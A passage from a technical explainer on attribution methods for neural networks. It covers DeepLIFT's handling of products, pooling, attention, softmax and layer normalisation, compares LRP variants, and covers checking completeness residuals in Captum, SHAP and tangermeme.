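Completeness also allows giving $b^0\,\Delta a$ to $a$ and $a\,\Delta b$ to $b$, which amounts to always switching $a$ before $b$. In the example, that would assign 0 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$. The symmetric rule is the natural choice when there is no reason to favour one factor.

Because the rule applies to operations, the scores depend on how a programmer wrote the network. The previous section computed the minimum of two inputs as $i_1 - \text{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$, and Rescale gave the inputs $(3, 1)$ scores of 0 and 1. If the programmer uses a built-in minimum instead, the symmetric rule gives each input 0.5, even though the function and the reference are the same.

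### Matrix products

Each entry of a matrix product $C = AB$ is a sum of products, $C_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}B_{ip}$. Applying the symmetric rule to every term gives

$$\Delta C = \Delta A\,\bar{B} + \bar{A}\,\Delta B$$

where $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ are the averages of each matrix over the two runs. If $G$ holds the multipliers that arrive at $C$ from above, the backward pass sends $G\bar{B}^\top$ to $A$ and $\bar{A}^\top G$ to $B$. These are the usual formulas for backpropagating through a matrix product, with averages in place of the actual values, so the rule adds almost no computation.

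The result is the exact Shapley value of the matrix product, even if every entry of both matrices counts as a separate player, because each term in the product involves only two entries and the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values of its terms. This exactness applies only to the product itself. In a network, $A$ and $B$ often depend on the same inputs, but the chain rule treats them as if they could switch independently, which causes the bias described in the previous section.

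### Max-pooling

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest number in a small window. Suppose the window has two positions, with reference values $(1, 3)$ and actual values $(5, 2)$. The output rises from 3 to 5.

The ordinary derivative of the maximum is 1 for the position with the larger actual value and 0 for the other. Using it as the multiplier gives the first position a contribution equal to its own change, $5 - 1 = 4$, although the output rose by only 2. The total is correct if the same position has the largest value in both runs. With shuffled DNA as the reference, for example, a motif detector's best match will usually be at a different position than in the actual sequence.

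Captum uses a different multiplier, which assigns a rise in the output entirely to the position with the largest actual value and a fall entirely to the position with the largest reference value. In the example, the first position gets 2 and the second gets 0. This always preserves completeness, because the chosen position's own value must have risen if the output rose and fallen if the output fell, so the code never divides by a zero difference.

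The total is exact, but its division between the positions is again a convention. The Shapley values in the example are 2.5 and −0.5, because the second position's fall from 3 to 2 would have lowered the output if the first had not risen. The pooling rule differs more from the Shapley values when several positions are redundant. If both values rise from 0 to 4, the rule assigns the entire 4 to one position and nothing to the other, while the Shapley value is 2 for each. If a sequence contains two equally good copies of a motif, one copy could therefore get a high score and the other a score of zero.

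Average pooling needs no special rule because it is a weighted sum.

### Attention weights and values

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, or list of numbers. An attention head lets tokens exchange information by computing three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. For each token, the head calculates scores by taking the dot product of the token's query with each key and dividing by a constant. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of all the values.

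The output is a product of two quantities that both change between the runs. The following numbers describe a head with two tokens whose values are single numbers:

| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on token 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Weight on token 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Value of token 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Value of token 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Output | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Three treatments of the product give different contributions:

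| Treatment | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Value 1 | Value 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric rule | 1 | −0.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Weights held at their actual values | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Only the symmetric rule accounts for the full change of 4. Holding the weights fixed leaves out 0.5, the amount by which the shift in attention would have raised the output if the values had stayed at their reference level.

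### Softmax

The contributions of the attention weights have to pass back through the softmax to the scores. Each weight depends on every score, because the softmax divides the exponential of one score by the sum of the exponentials of all of them. An exact Shapley calculation over many scores takes too much computation, so the practical approach is to break the softmax into simple steps. The exponential has one input, so its chord slope is exact, and the sum is linear. The division has two inputs, the exponential and the sum, and the symmetric rule splits the change between them.

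The weights in the example above arise if the scores are $(0, 0)$ on the reference and $(\ln 3, 0)$ on the actual input. Only the first score changes, so it should receive the weights' entire contribution, $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. The exponentials go from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$ and their sum from 2 to 4. For the first weight, the symmetric rule gives 0.75 to the exponential and −0.5 to the sum. The change in the sum comes entirely from that exponential, so the net result is 0.25, the true change in the weight. The same steps give −0.25 for the second weight, so the first score receives the full 0.75.

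If several scores change, the total is still exact, but how it is split among them is a convention. With actual scores of $(\ln 3, \ln 2)$, the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The step-by-step calculation assigns 0.3 to the first score and −0.2 to the second, while their Shapley values are about 0.26 and −0.16. The results differ because the division step treats the exponential and the sum as independent, although the sum includes the exponential.

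Before taking the exponential, software shifts the scores by subtracting the largest from each, which leaves the weights unchanged and prevents the exponentials from becoming too large to store. The largest score usually differs between the two runs, so the shifted scores change by different amounts from the original ones. Captum corrects for this one score at a time, by multiplying by the ratio of the shifted change to the original change. With scores of $(\ln 3, \ln 2)$, the first shifted score is 0 in both runs, because that score is the largest in one run and tied for largest in the other. Tracing the code by hand gives the first score a contribution of 0 to the first weight and the second score the entire rise of 0.1, although the rise in the second score lowered that weight. With scores of $(\ln 3, 0)$, the contribution disappears, because the only shifted score that changed corresponds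 to an original score that did not change.

Subtracting the same number from the scores in both runs would avoid this and leave the differences between the runs unchanged. Using the largest score across both runs as that number still prevents overflow.

Captum uses another rule if the programmer uses the ready-made softmax layer (`nn.Softmax`). This rule divides each weight's change by the change in its own score and ignores the effect of one score on the other weights. In the two-token example, the first score receives 1 instead of 0.75, because the −0.25 from the second weight reaches only the second score, whose difference is zero.

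Using the plain gradient for the softmax attributes 0.62 to the first score instead of 0.75. The error is much larger when attention concentrates on one token. With scores of 10 and 0, the first weight is about 0.99995, but the gradient accounts for less than a thousandth of its rise from 0.5. With two scores, the softmax is a sigmoid of their difference, so it saturates as a sigmoid does.

### Layer normalisation

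Transformers keep their numbers in a stable range by normalising each token's vector. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the features and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \text{Var}(x)}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A learned scaling and shift usually follow, which are linear.

Normalisation, like the softmax, breaks into simple steps. Subtracting the mean is linear. The variance is an average of squares, and each square has an exact chord slope, as does the inverse square root. The last step multiplies the centred value by the inverse standard deviation. Both factors change between the runs, so the symmetric rule has to divide the change in their product between them. This is the only step that relies on a convention.

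The plain gradient handles normalisation badly. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved in *XAI for Transformers* that passing gradient × input scores back through normalisation multiplies their total by $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \text{Var}(x))$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, almost nothing of the total remains. This happens because the total is the rate at which the output changes when all the inputs grow in proportion, and normalisation removes nearly all of that growth. Individual scores can remain large, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

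An example with four features also shows a problem with the reference-based rule. The features are $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reference is all zeros. The target is $y_1$, which equals 1 apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$.

| Treatment | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chord slopes and symmetric rule | 79.6 | −79.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
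| Standard deviation held fixed | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The scores of about 80 and −79 sum correctly but are useless. The reference has a variance of 0, so its inverse standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or about 316. On the actual input, the inverse standard deviation is 1. The symmetric rule averages these two values and multiplies the centred feature by the result, about 159. It then assigns −158 to the fall in the inverse standard deviation and spreads this over all four features.

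A reference with a realistic variance avoids these large cancelling scores. For a language model, another real sentence is therefore safer than a vector of zeros. Checking the variance at every normalisation is also worthwhile, because a completeness check will not detect the problem.

### Holding attention weights and standard deviations fixed

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) offers a simpler approach. It distributes the output's value instead of a difference from a reference, and conserves the total. Ali and colleagues proposed treating attention weights and standard deviations as constants. The attention head and the normalisation then become linear layers, and LRP's proportional rule applies. For an attention head, with $p_{ij}$ for the weight of token $i$ in output $j$,

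$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

In the two-token example, this splits the output of 5 into 4.5 for the first value and 0.5 for the second. These contributions sum to the output, so conservation holds, even though the same step did not account for the change from the reference.

The method needs very little code. The programmer marks the two quantities as constants (detaching, in PyTorch) and then runs ordinary gradient × input. The backward pass can be faster because it has fewer operations.

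Ali and colleagues also gave a reason for holding the attention weights constant. A token affects the output through both its value and the attention weights. They showed that, for suitably centred inputs, gradient × input adds an excess equal to twice the gradient-weighted covariance between the scores and the token vectors. The factor of two arises because each score is a product of a query and a key, and gradient × input counts that product twice. The covariance is probably not zero, since the scores depend on the token vectors.

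They tested both changes on nine datasets of text, molecules and digits. In one test, they started from a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured the average probability of the correct class along the way. A good ranking raises the probability quickly:

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | Molecules (BACE) |
|---|---|---|---|
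| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.624 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.645 |
| Standard deviations fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.702 |
| Both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.707 |

Most of the improvement came from normalisation. Fixing only the attention weights made little difference and was slightly worse than gradient × input on two of these three datasets. Fixing the attention weights helped more in a second test on SST-2, which removed the least relevant tokens first. In that test, fixing them as well as the standard deviations reduced the error from 1.78 to 1.56.

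Conservation also improved, and Ali and colleagues attributed the small remaining errors to biases. For a digit classifier, the gradient × input totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they should have matched. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives further evidence from a vision transformer. Using the full gradient through the attention block lowered a measure of how well scores concentrate on the object, from 0.711 to 0.624.

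Holding the attention weights fixed means that queries and keys receive no relevance, so the scores cannot show why a head attended to one token rather than another. If a word matters only because it directs attention elsewhere, its score does not include that effect. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that this early implementation also had no LRP rule for the activation functions between attention layers. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing rules for transformers also violate conservation by ignoring the positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence.

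### Propagating through the softmax

Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) argued in *AttnLRP* that cutting off the softmax and the normalisation avoids the problem of attributing nonlinear operations without solving it. Their method also sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

AttnLRP passes relevance through activation functions unchanged, which corresponds to the slope $f(z)/z$ of ε-LRP. For a product, it splits each term's relevance equally between the two factors. This is the symmetric rule with zero as the reference value of both factors, because the average of a number and zero is half the number. LRP and difference-from-reference methods therefore treat products the same way, apart from the choice of reference. Achtibat and colleagues also connect one of their rules to the Shapley value.

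For the softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation at the actual scores. With $R_i$ for the relevance of weight $p_i$, the relevance of score $s_i$ is

$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R_i - p_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Substituting $R_j = p_j M_j$ gives the derivative of the softmax multiplied by $s_i$, which is gradient × input applied to the softmax. It also saturates when attention concentrates on one token.

The rule doesn't conserve relevance among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the difference to a hidden bias, because a softmax of $N$ zeros outputs $1/N$, not zero. They count this relevance as preserved, and found that most ways of reassigning it to the scores led to severe numerical instability.

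The hidden bias can take a large share of the output. In the two-token example, the output of 5 splits evenly between the values and the weights. The first weight gets 2.25 of the weights' 2.5 and the second gets 0.25. With scores of $(\ln 3, 0)$, the rule passes 0.41 to the first score and nothing to the second. The remaining 2.09 goes to the bias, so the values and scores together account for only 2.91 of the output.

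The rule's relevances also change when the same constant is added to every score, even though the attention weights do not. Adding 10 to both scores, for example, changes the relevances to 4.16 and −3.75. This can happen in practice because a bias in the keys adds the same amount to all of a query's scores. DeepLIFT's differences from reference remove the constant if it is the same in both runs.

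Despite these weaknesses, Achtibat and colleagues reported more faithful attributions than competing methods on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, and on vision transformers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) used AttnLRP to steer models that describe images, adjusting keys and values during generation to increase the relevance of the image. On questions about whether an object was present, this raised one model's average accuracy from 79.8% to 87.9%. The result supports using the scores for steering, but it doesn't show that they divide the output accurately among the tokens.

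Both sets of rules are still in use. Methods for estimating the effects of internal components, such as the one in *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), treat attention weights and standard deviations as fixed and use the half split for gates.

### Comparing the rules with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly, using leave-one-out as the standard. Leave-one-out, another name for occluding one feature at a time, depends only on the network's inputs and outputs, so how the calculation is arranged internally cannot affect it.

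AttnLRP's half split depends on how the network groups the factors of a product. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. If the network computes $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$, the 4 receives 12 and the other two factors receive 6 each. If it computes $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$, the 2 receives 12 instead. DeepLIFT's symmetric rule has the same weakness with a zero reference, because it also divides each product equally. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every factor under both groupings, since removing any factor reduces the product to zero. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give 8 to each factor.

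The problem also occurs in trained networks. You et al. built two attention models to classify digits, leaving out the softmax so that the order of the matrix products didn't affect the output. The models shared their weights and computed the same function, with 85% accuracy. AttnLRP's scores for the two models had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave both models identical scores, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method that doesn't depend on the order of the products can still disagree with leave-one-out.

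The main experiment used BERT, a twelve-layer language model, on two sets of film reviews. The researchers masked one token at a time and correlated the change in the output with each method's scores. They also removed tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. A larger gap indicates a better ranking.

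| Method | Correlation, SST | Gap, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Fixing the attention weights more than doubled the correlation on the short reviews of SST but made almost no difference on the longer ones of IMDB. You et al. concluded that the softmax rule is a major source of error. However, fixing the attention weights removes both the softmax rule and the equal split between weights and values, so either change could be responsible for the improvement.

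They then fixed the attention weights in only some of the layers. On SST, most of the benefit came from the second half of the network. Fixing layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than fixing all twelve, while fixing layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. They report consistent gains in the middle and later layers, but their detailed IMDB results fit this pattern less well. Fixing the first seven layers raised the IMDB correlation from 0.25 to 0.30, and fixing only the last two lowered it to 0.20.

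The gaps also raise doubts about leave-one-out as a standard. On IMDB, both LRP methods ranked tokens far better, with gaps above 6, compared with 3.14 for leave-one-out. A long review often contains several words that express the same opinion, so masking any one of them changes little, as in the saturation example. Low agreement with leave-one-out on such texts may therefore reflect a fault in the standard. The researchers also used different units for the two measures on IMDB, masking single tokens for the correlations but removing blocks of 16 tokens for the curves.

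You et al. tested only BERT and small digit models, so their results may not hold for the much larger language models on which Achtibat et al. tested AttnLRP. As a possible remedy, You et al. suggest treating a larger part of the attention block as a single operation when passing relevance back, which would leave fewer internal steps for the arrangement to affect, but they did not develop such a rule.

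## Running the method in code and checking that the scores add up

Every rule so far, including those for products and attention, changes the backward pass only at a single operation, and a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow computes the rest of the pass. If a program has no rule for an operation, it still produces scores that often look plausible, so each run needs a check that the scores add up to the output's difference from reference.

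### The procedure as a program

Captum runs the input and the reference together, as two rows of one batch. Each nonlinear operation then has both of its values at hand when the backward pass reaches it. For operations with one input, the procedure is:

```
chord_backward(g, z, z_ref, h, h_ref):
    dz = z - z_ref
    dh = h - h_ref
    if |dz| < threshold:  return g * derivative(z)
    otherwise:            return g * dh / dz

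install chord_backward on every one-input nonlinear operation
out, out_ref = network([x, x_ref])       # store z and h for both rows
m            = backpropagate from out[target] to x
scores       = m * (x - x_ref)
residual     = sum(scores) - (out[target] - out_ref[target])
remove chord_backward
```

Here `g` is the multiplier that arrives from above. Weighted sums keep their ordinary derivative.

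The two rows must not affect each other, but in training mode they can, because batch normalisation computes its statistics over the whole batch. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also makes the rows differ for reasons unrelated to the input. SHAP's documentation mentions both problems. Switching a PyTorch model to evaluation mode before computing scores avoids them.

Many ReLUs overwrite their input to save memory, so Captum copies the input before the operation runs. Captum uses a reference of all zeros if the user supplies none, which makes it easy to use this reference by accident.

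With several references, Captum pairs every input with every reference. Ten inputs and 20 references make 200 pairs, or 400 rows, since each pair has one row for the input and one for the reference, so memory can run out quickly. The program has to multiply each pair's multipliers by that pair's differences before averaging. Suppose a feature has multipliers of 1 and 3 against two references, and differences of 4 and 2. Its contributions are 4 and 6, which average 5. Multiplying the average multiplier, 2, by the average difference, 3, would incorrectly give 6.

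### Operations that hooks miss

PyTorch programmers usually build a network from modules, objects such as `nn.ReLU`. A hook is a function that PyTorch runs whenever a module receives data or passes back a gradient. Captum's forward hooks store the values, and its backward hooks replace the slope.

The forward code can also call a function directly, as in `torch.exp(x)`. This creates no module to attach a hook to, so backpropagation uses the ordinary derivative without warning the user. If $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the exponential rises by 6.39, but using the derivative at 2 gives $x$ a contribution of 14.78.

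Captum's 2026 source code adds a second mechanism, which intercepts selected function calls during the forward pass. It covers:

- exponentials, squares, inverse square roots and clamping
- ReLU, leaky ReLU, ELU, SELU, GELU, sigmoid, tanh and softplus
- products, quotients, minima and maxima of two quantities
- matrix products, max-pooling, maxima along one dimension and softmax

Every other call keeps its ordinary gradient. This is correct for linear operations but not for logarithms, square roots, powers other than the square, or SiLU, an activation function common in language models. A hand-written layer normalisation can therefore work if it multiplies by `rsqrt`, the inverse square root, which is supported, but fail if it divides by `sqrt`, which is not. PyTorch's ready-made `layer_norm` is also unsupported, as is its fused attention function, which computes scores, softmax and weighted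 average in one call. Many transformers use both, so they may need rewriting before Captum's scores add up.

Captum also cannot access the gates inside PyTorch's built-in recurrent layers (LSTM and GRU), so users have to write their own versions. It still does not implement RevealCancel.

The advice in Captum's *FAQ* to avoid direct calls with DeepLIFT is out of date for the operations on the list, but it is still good advice for anyone with an older release. Users can check whether their release has the new mechanism, `_DeepLiftTensorOpMode`, by searching for that name in its `deep_lift.py` file.

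The new mechanism decides whether a tensor (an array of numbers) contains paired rows by checking whether its first dimension has an even size. Some models put the sequence position first and the batch second. For these models, if the sequence has an even length, the code wrongly treats its first half as the actual input and its second half as the reference.

### Modules used twice

A programmer may reuse one ReLU module after several layers. This doesn't affect predictions, because a ReLU has no weights. But Captum stores the values on the module, so each use overwrites the values from the previous one. During the backward pass, the hook for the last use reads the stored values and deletes them, and the hook for the earlier use then fails with an error because the values are gone. Without that deletion, the earlier ReLU would get a slope calculated from the later one's values.

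Creating a separate module for each use solves the problem. In the 2026 version, calling a supported function directly also solves it, because each call keeps its own record.

### SHAP's DeepExplainer and the original DeepLIFT code

For TensorFlow, SHAP's DeepExplainer chooses which derivatives to replace by type of operation instead of by module. In an older copy of the source, SHAP's *deep_tf.py* temporarily changes TensorFlow's table of derivatives, runs backpropagation and then restores the table. The replacement therefore applies to an exponential wherever it occurs in the code, but types of operation without a SHAP rule keep their ordinary derivative. SHAP's package description describes its PyTorch support as preliminary.

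SHAP can warn about modules it doesn't recognise. In 2024, a GitHub user reported this warning for a module called Chomp1d. A layer with that name usually only trims padding from a sequence. The ordinary derivative is exact for that operation, so the warning does not always mean that the scores are wrong.

The original DeepLIFT code rebuilds a saved Keras network from DeepLIFT's own layers instead of overriding parts of the existing network. Each layer keeps separate multipliers for positive and negative contributions, which RevealCancel needs. The code has to provide its own version of each layer, so it supports only dense and convolutional layers with linear, ReLU, PReLU, sigmoid or softmax activations. kundajelab recommends checking that the rebuilt network makes the same predictions as the original. A faulty conversion would produce scores that add up, but for the wrong network.

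The packages also differ in their default target. The original code computes contributions to the logit unless the user chooses another layer. Captum and SHAP use whatever the model outputs, so if the model ends in a softmax, the user has to remove it to get contributions to a logit. The usage example in Captum's source computes contributions to a class probability.

The fastest implementation depends on the number of inputs and references. DeepExplainer processes one input at a time with all its references, so it is slow when there are many inputs and a single reference. For that case, kundajelab recommends DeepExplain, the software by Ancona and colleagues. But DeepExplain uses ordinary derivatives for products, so its scores may not add up for networks with gates or attention.

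### Small denominators and low precision

The chord slope is one difference divided by another, and a computer stores the values being subtracted with limited precision. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers in the usual 32-bit format are about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ apart. If a sigmoid's pre-activation rises from 1 by one such step, the output should rise by about $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$, but neighbouring numbers near the output, 0.73, are $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. The computed rise is therefore either 0 or $6 \times 10^{-8}$, which gives a slope of 0 or 0.5 instead of the true value, 0.197.

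The error matters when large changes cancel. If one input raises the pre-activation by 1 and another lowers it by almost exactly 1, rounding can leave a difference of this size. The inputs should then contribute about 0.197 and −0.197. With the wrong slope, they contribute 0.5 and −0.5, or both contribute zero, but the total is still correct to about seven decimal places.

Switching to the derivative below a threshold prevents this, provided the threshold is high enough. Captum's default is $10^{-10}$, which at this scale covers only differences of exactly zero, but users can adjust it to the precision of their model. SHAP's TensorFlow code uses $10^{-6}$ for most operations, which would cover the example. In 16-bit half precision, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so even SHAP's threshold would be too low. Running the attribution in 32-bit or 64-bit precision is safer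 than raising the threshold that far.

Some safeguards can introduce errors. PyHealth, a library for medical models, multiplies the ordinary derivative by the ratio of the chord slope to the derivative, and replaces any infinite ratio with 1. In the saturation example, a ReLU that has switched off has a derivative of 0 but a chord slope of 0.5. No finite factor can turn 0 into 0.5, so this approach fails there unless other code handles the case.

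### The completeness residual

The last quantity in the pseudocode is the completeness residual, which Captum and the genomics library tangermeme call the convergence delta:

$$r = \sum_i C(x_i \to t) - \Delta t$$

Apart from rounding, $r$ should be zero, because the chain rule preserves completeness if every local rule does.

The two-unit network from the earlier sections shows what a missing rule does. Between the reference $(0, 0)$ and the input $(2, 1)$, its output rises by 7. Suppose the first ReLU is a module and the second is a direct call that the library misses. The second unit then gets its derivative at the actual input, which is 0, instead of its chord slope of $1/2$:

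| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ReLUs handled | 17/3 | 4/3 | 7 | 0 |
| Second ReLU missed | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 | −3 |

The residual of −3 is the contribution through the second unit that went missing.

Scores for inner layers can locate the fault, because the contributions of any complete layer must also sum to the output's change. Captum computes these scores by multiplying the layer's multipliers by its difference from reference. In this network, the ReLU outputs contribute 4 and 3, which sum to the correct 7, but the ReLU inputs contribute 4 and 0, so the fault is at the ReLUs. If connections skip the chosen layer, the sum must include their contributions too.

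### A missing rule in a trained network

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial, shows the same fault in a trained model. The model, BPNet, reads 2,114 letters of DNA and predicts how strongly the protein GATA2 binds there and at which of 1,000 positions. The tutorial inserts a strong GATA2 motif into a random sequence and uses 20 shuffled references. For the overall strength of binding, the residuals were at most about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

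The positions required an extra step to reduce 1,000 logits to a single number, so the tutorial multiplied each logit by its softmax probability and added the products. tangermeme had no rule for this operation, and the residuals rose to between 0.66 and 1.40. Once the tutorial registered the product as nonlinear, every residual fell below $10^{-6}$.

The faulty scores still highlighted the motif, but too strongly. For a weaker version of the motif, the faulty scores showed a recognisable pattern that disappeared after the correction. The corrected scores agree with the model's predictions, which showed no clear binding peak for the weak motif. Scores that resemble a known motif are therefore poor evidence that the software worked.

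tangermeme warns automatically when residuals are too high. The version of Captum in the tutorial returned the same faulty scores in silence. Captum's 2026 source has a rule for this product, but it still reports residuals only on request.

### Measuring the residual correctly

A large residual can also come from the way the check is done. Captum computes residuals after applying any custom function the user supplies. In the tutorial, this function gave scores to all four possible letters at each position, so the sum included letters that were not in the sequence. The residuals were between −2.3 and −3.8, although the scores were correct. Without the function, the residuals were about $10^{-7}$.

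The check should also treat each reference separately, because residuals of 1 and −1 average to zero. By default, SHAP checks the average over the background set, and the older source code stops with an error if that average is off by 0.01 or more. A fixed limit can be too loose or too strict. If a probability rises from 0.500 to 0.505, scores of zero for every feature would pass, while for an output around 10,000, rounding in 32-bit precision could exceed the limit by itself. Comparing the residual with the change in output is more informative, unless that change is close to zero.

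In that older version, the check also needs a stored mean output for the background set. There is no stored mean when a function generates new references for each input, so users who take shuffled DNA sequences as references have to turn the check off and compute the residual themselves.

The tests for the R package innsight, in win-builder's *test DeepSHAP* (2023), compare the sum of the scores for the final output with the change in that output, and the sum of the scores for the pre-activation with the change in the pre-activation. They require a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$, or a typical error below 0.0001. Comparing scores for one with the change in the other produces a large residual even if both calculations are correct. For example, if the logit rises from 0 to 4, the probability rises by only 0.48, so comparing the sum of the logit scores with the change in probability gives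 a residual of 3.52.

The following signs help to tell the faults apart:

| Fault | Sign | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported operation | Large residual that varies between references | It stays the same in 64-bit precision; inner layers show where it starts |
| Check uses another target | Large residual, often with a different scale from the output | Print the target's value in both runs |
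| Scores explain the wrong class | No residual if the check uses the same class | Print the class label |
| Check uses other references | Residual equals the difference between the two reference outputs | Save the references and reuse them |
| Model in training mode | Scores change when the same pair runs again | Switch to evaluation mode |
| Rounding | Small residual | It shrinks sharply in 64-bit precision |

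Rounding errors depend on the hardware and the numerical precision. In the tutorial, moving the BPNet calculation from a CPU to a GPU raised the residuals from about $10^{-7}$ to between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$. In 64-bit precision, they fell below $10^{-15}$ on both. The rule of thumb in tangermeme is that residuals regularly above 0.01 come from a missing rule and residuals below 0.001 come from rounding. These limits are based on models like BPNet. If the cause is unclear, a 64-bit run is a better test.

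### Correct totals with a wrong division

The residual is a single number, while an image of a handwritten digit has 784 scores. Swapping the scores of any two pixels leaves the residual unchanged, so checking it cannot detect whether a program returns features in the wrong order. The layer-normalisation example with scores of about 80 and −79 would also pass this check.

tangermeme's correction for BPNet has a weakness of this kind. The rule that the tutorial registers divides the change in each product by the change in the corresponding logit. Like Captum's rule for the ready-made softmax layer, it ignores the effect of each logit on the other probabilities.

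Take the product layer alone, with two logits that go from $(1, 0)$ on the reference to $(1.01, 2)$ on the actual input. The sum of the products rises by 1.0007:

| | First logit | Second logit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the logit | 0.01 | 2 | |
| Contribution under the registered rule | −0.457 | 1.458 | 1.0007 |
| Shapley value | 0.005 | 0.996 | 1.0007 |

The first logit hardly moved, but its probability fell from 0.73 to 0.27 because the second logit rose. The rule attributes this fall to the first logit and gives it a multiplier of about −46, which then passes back to every DNA letter that affected that logit. The residual is zero despite this error, so the near-zero residuals in the tutorial confirm that the corrected BPNet scores have the right total but don't rule out similar errors in the scores of individual letters.

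## Judging whether the scores describe the network

It is harder to check how a method divides the total than to check the total itself, because nobody knows the correct division for a trained network. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that they could not think of an experiment that separated three possible faults: an unnatural test input, a network that behaves oddly and a bad attribution method. In one of their photographs, for example, the scores highlighted both a butterfly and the leaf behind it. The network may have used the leaf, so the scores could be correct even though they look wrong.

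A user can still find some faults by comparing DeepLIFT's scores with those from a method that makes fewer approximations, removing features to see whether the output changes as the scores predict, or randomising the network's weights to see whether the scores change at all.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves the input in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way. With $\alpha$ for the fraction of the line covered so far, the contribution of input $i$ is

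$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from calculus. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$. Software approximates the integral with a sum over finitely many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise increasing the number of steps until the sum is close enough to $f(x) - f(x')$.

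### Why Rescale is exact for one nonlinear layer

Take a network with one hidden layer and a linear output:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\, g(z_j), \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\, x_i$$

Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it also moves in a straight line, $z_j(\alpha) = z_j^0 + \alpha\,\Delta z_j$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$ is $\sum_j v_j\, w_{ji}\, g'(z_j(\alpha))$. Inserting it in the definition gives

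$$\phi_i = \Delta x_i \sum_j v_j\, w_{ji} \int_0^1 g'(z_j^0 + \alpha\,\Delta z_j)\, d\alpha = \Delta x_i \sum_j v_j\, w_{ji}\, \frac{\Delta h_j}{\Delta z_j}$$

The integral of the derivative along a straight line is the change in $g$ divided by $\Delta z_j$, which is the chord slope, so the right-hand side is the Rescale contribution. If $\Delta z_j = 0$, the pre-activation is constant and the integral is $g'(z_j)$, the derivative that Rescale also uses in that case.

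Now let the output pass through another nonlinear function $G$, so that the network computes $G(y)$ with $y = c + \sum_j v_j h_j$. For each hidden unit, the two methods use different factors:

$$\text{integrated gradients: } \int_0^1 G'(y(\alpha))\, g'(z_j(\alpha))\, d\alpha \qquad\quad \text{Rescale: } \frac{\Delta G}{\Delta y} \cdot \frac{\Delta h_j}{\Delta z_j}$$

The average of the product equals the product of the averages only if the two slopes are uncorrelated along the path. Also, $\Delta G/\Delta y$ equals the average of $G'$ along the path only if $y$ changes at a constant rate, and that rate changes whenever a hidden unit's slope does.

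The equality still holds if every hidden unit responds linearly between the two runs, because $y$ then changes at a constant rate and the inner slopes are constant.

### Two networks that compute the same function

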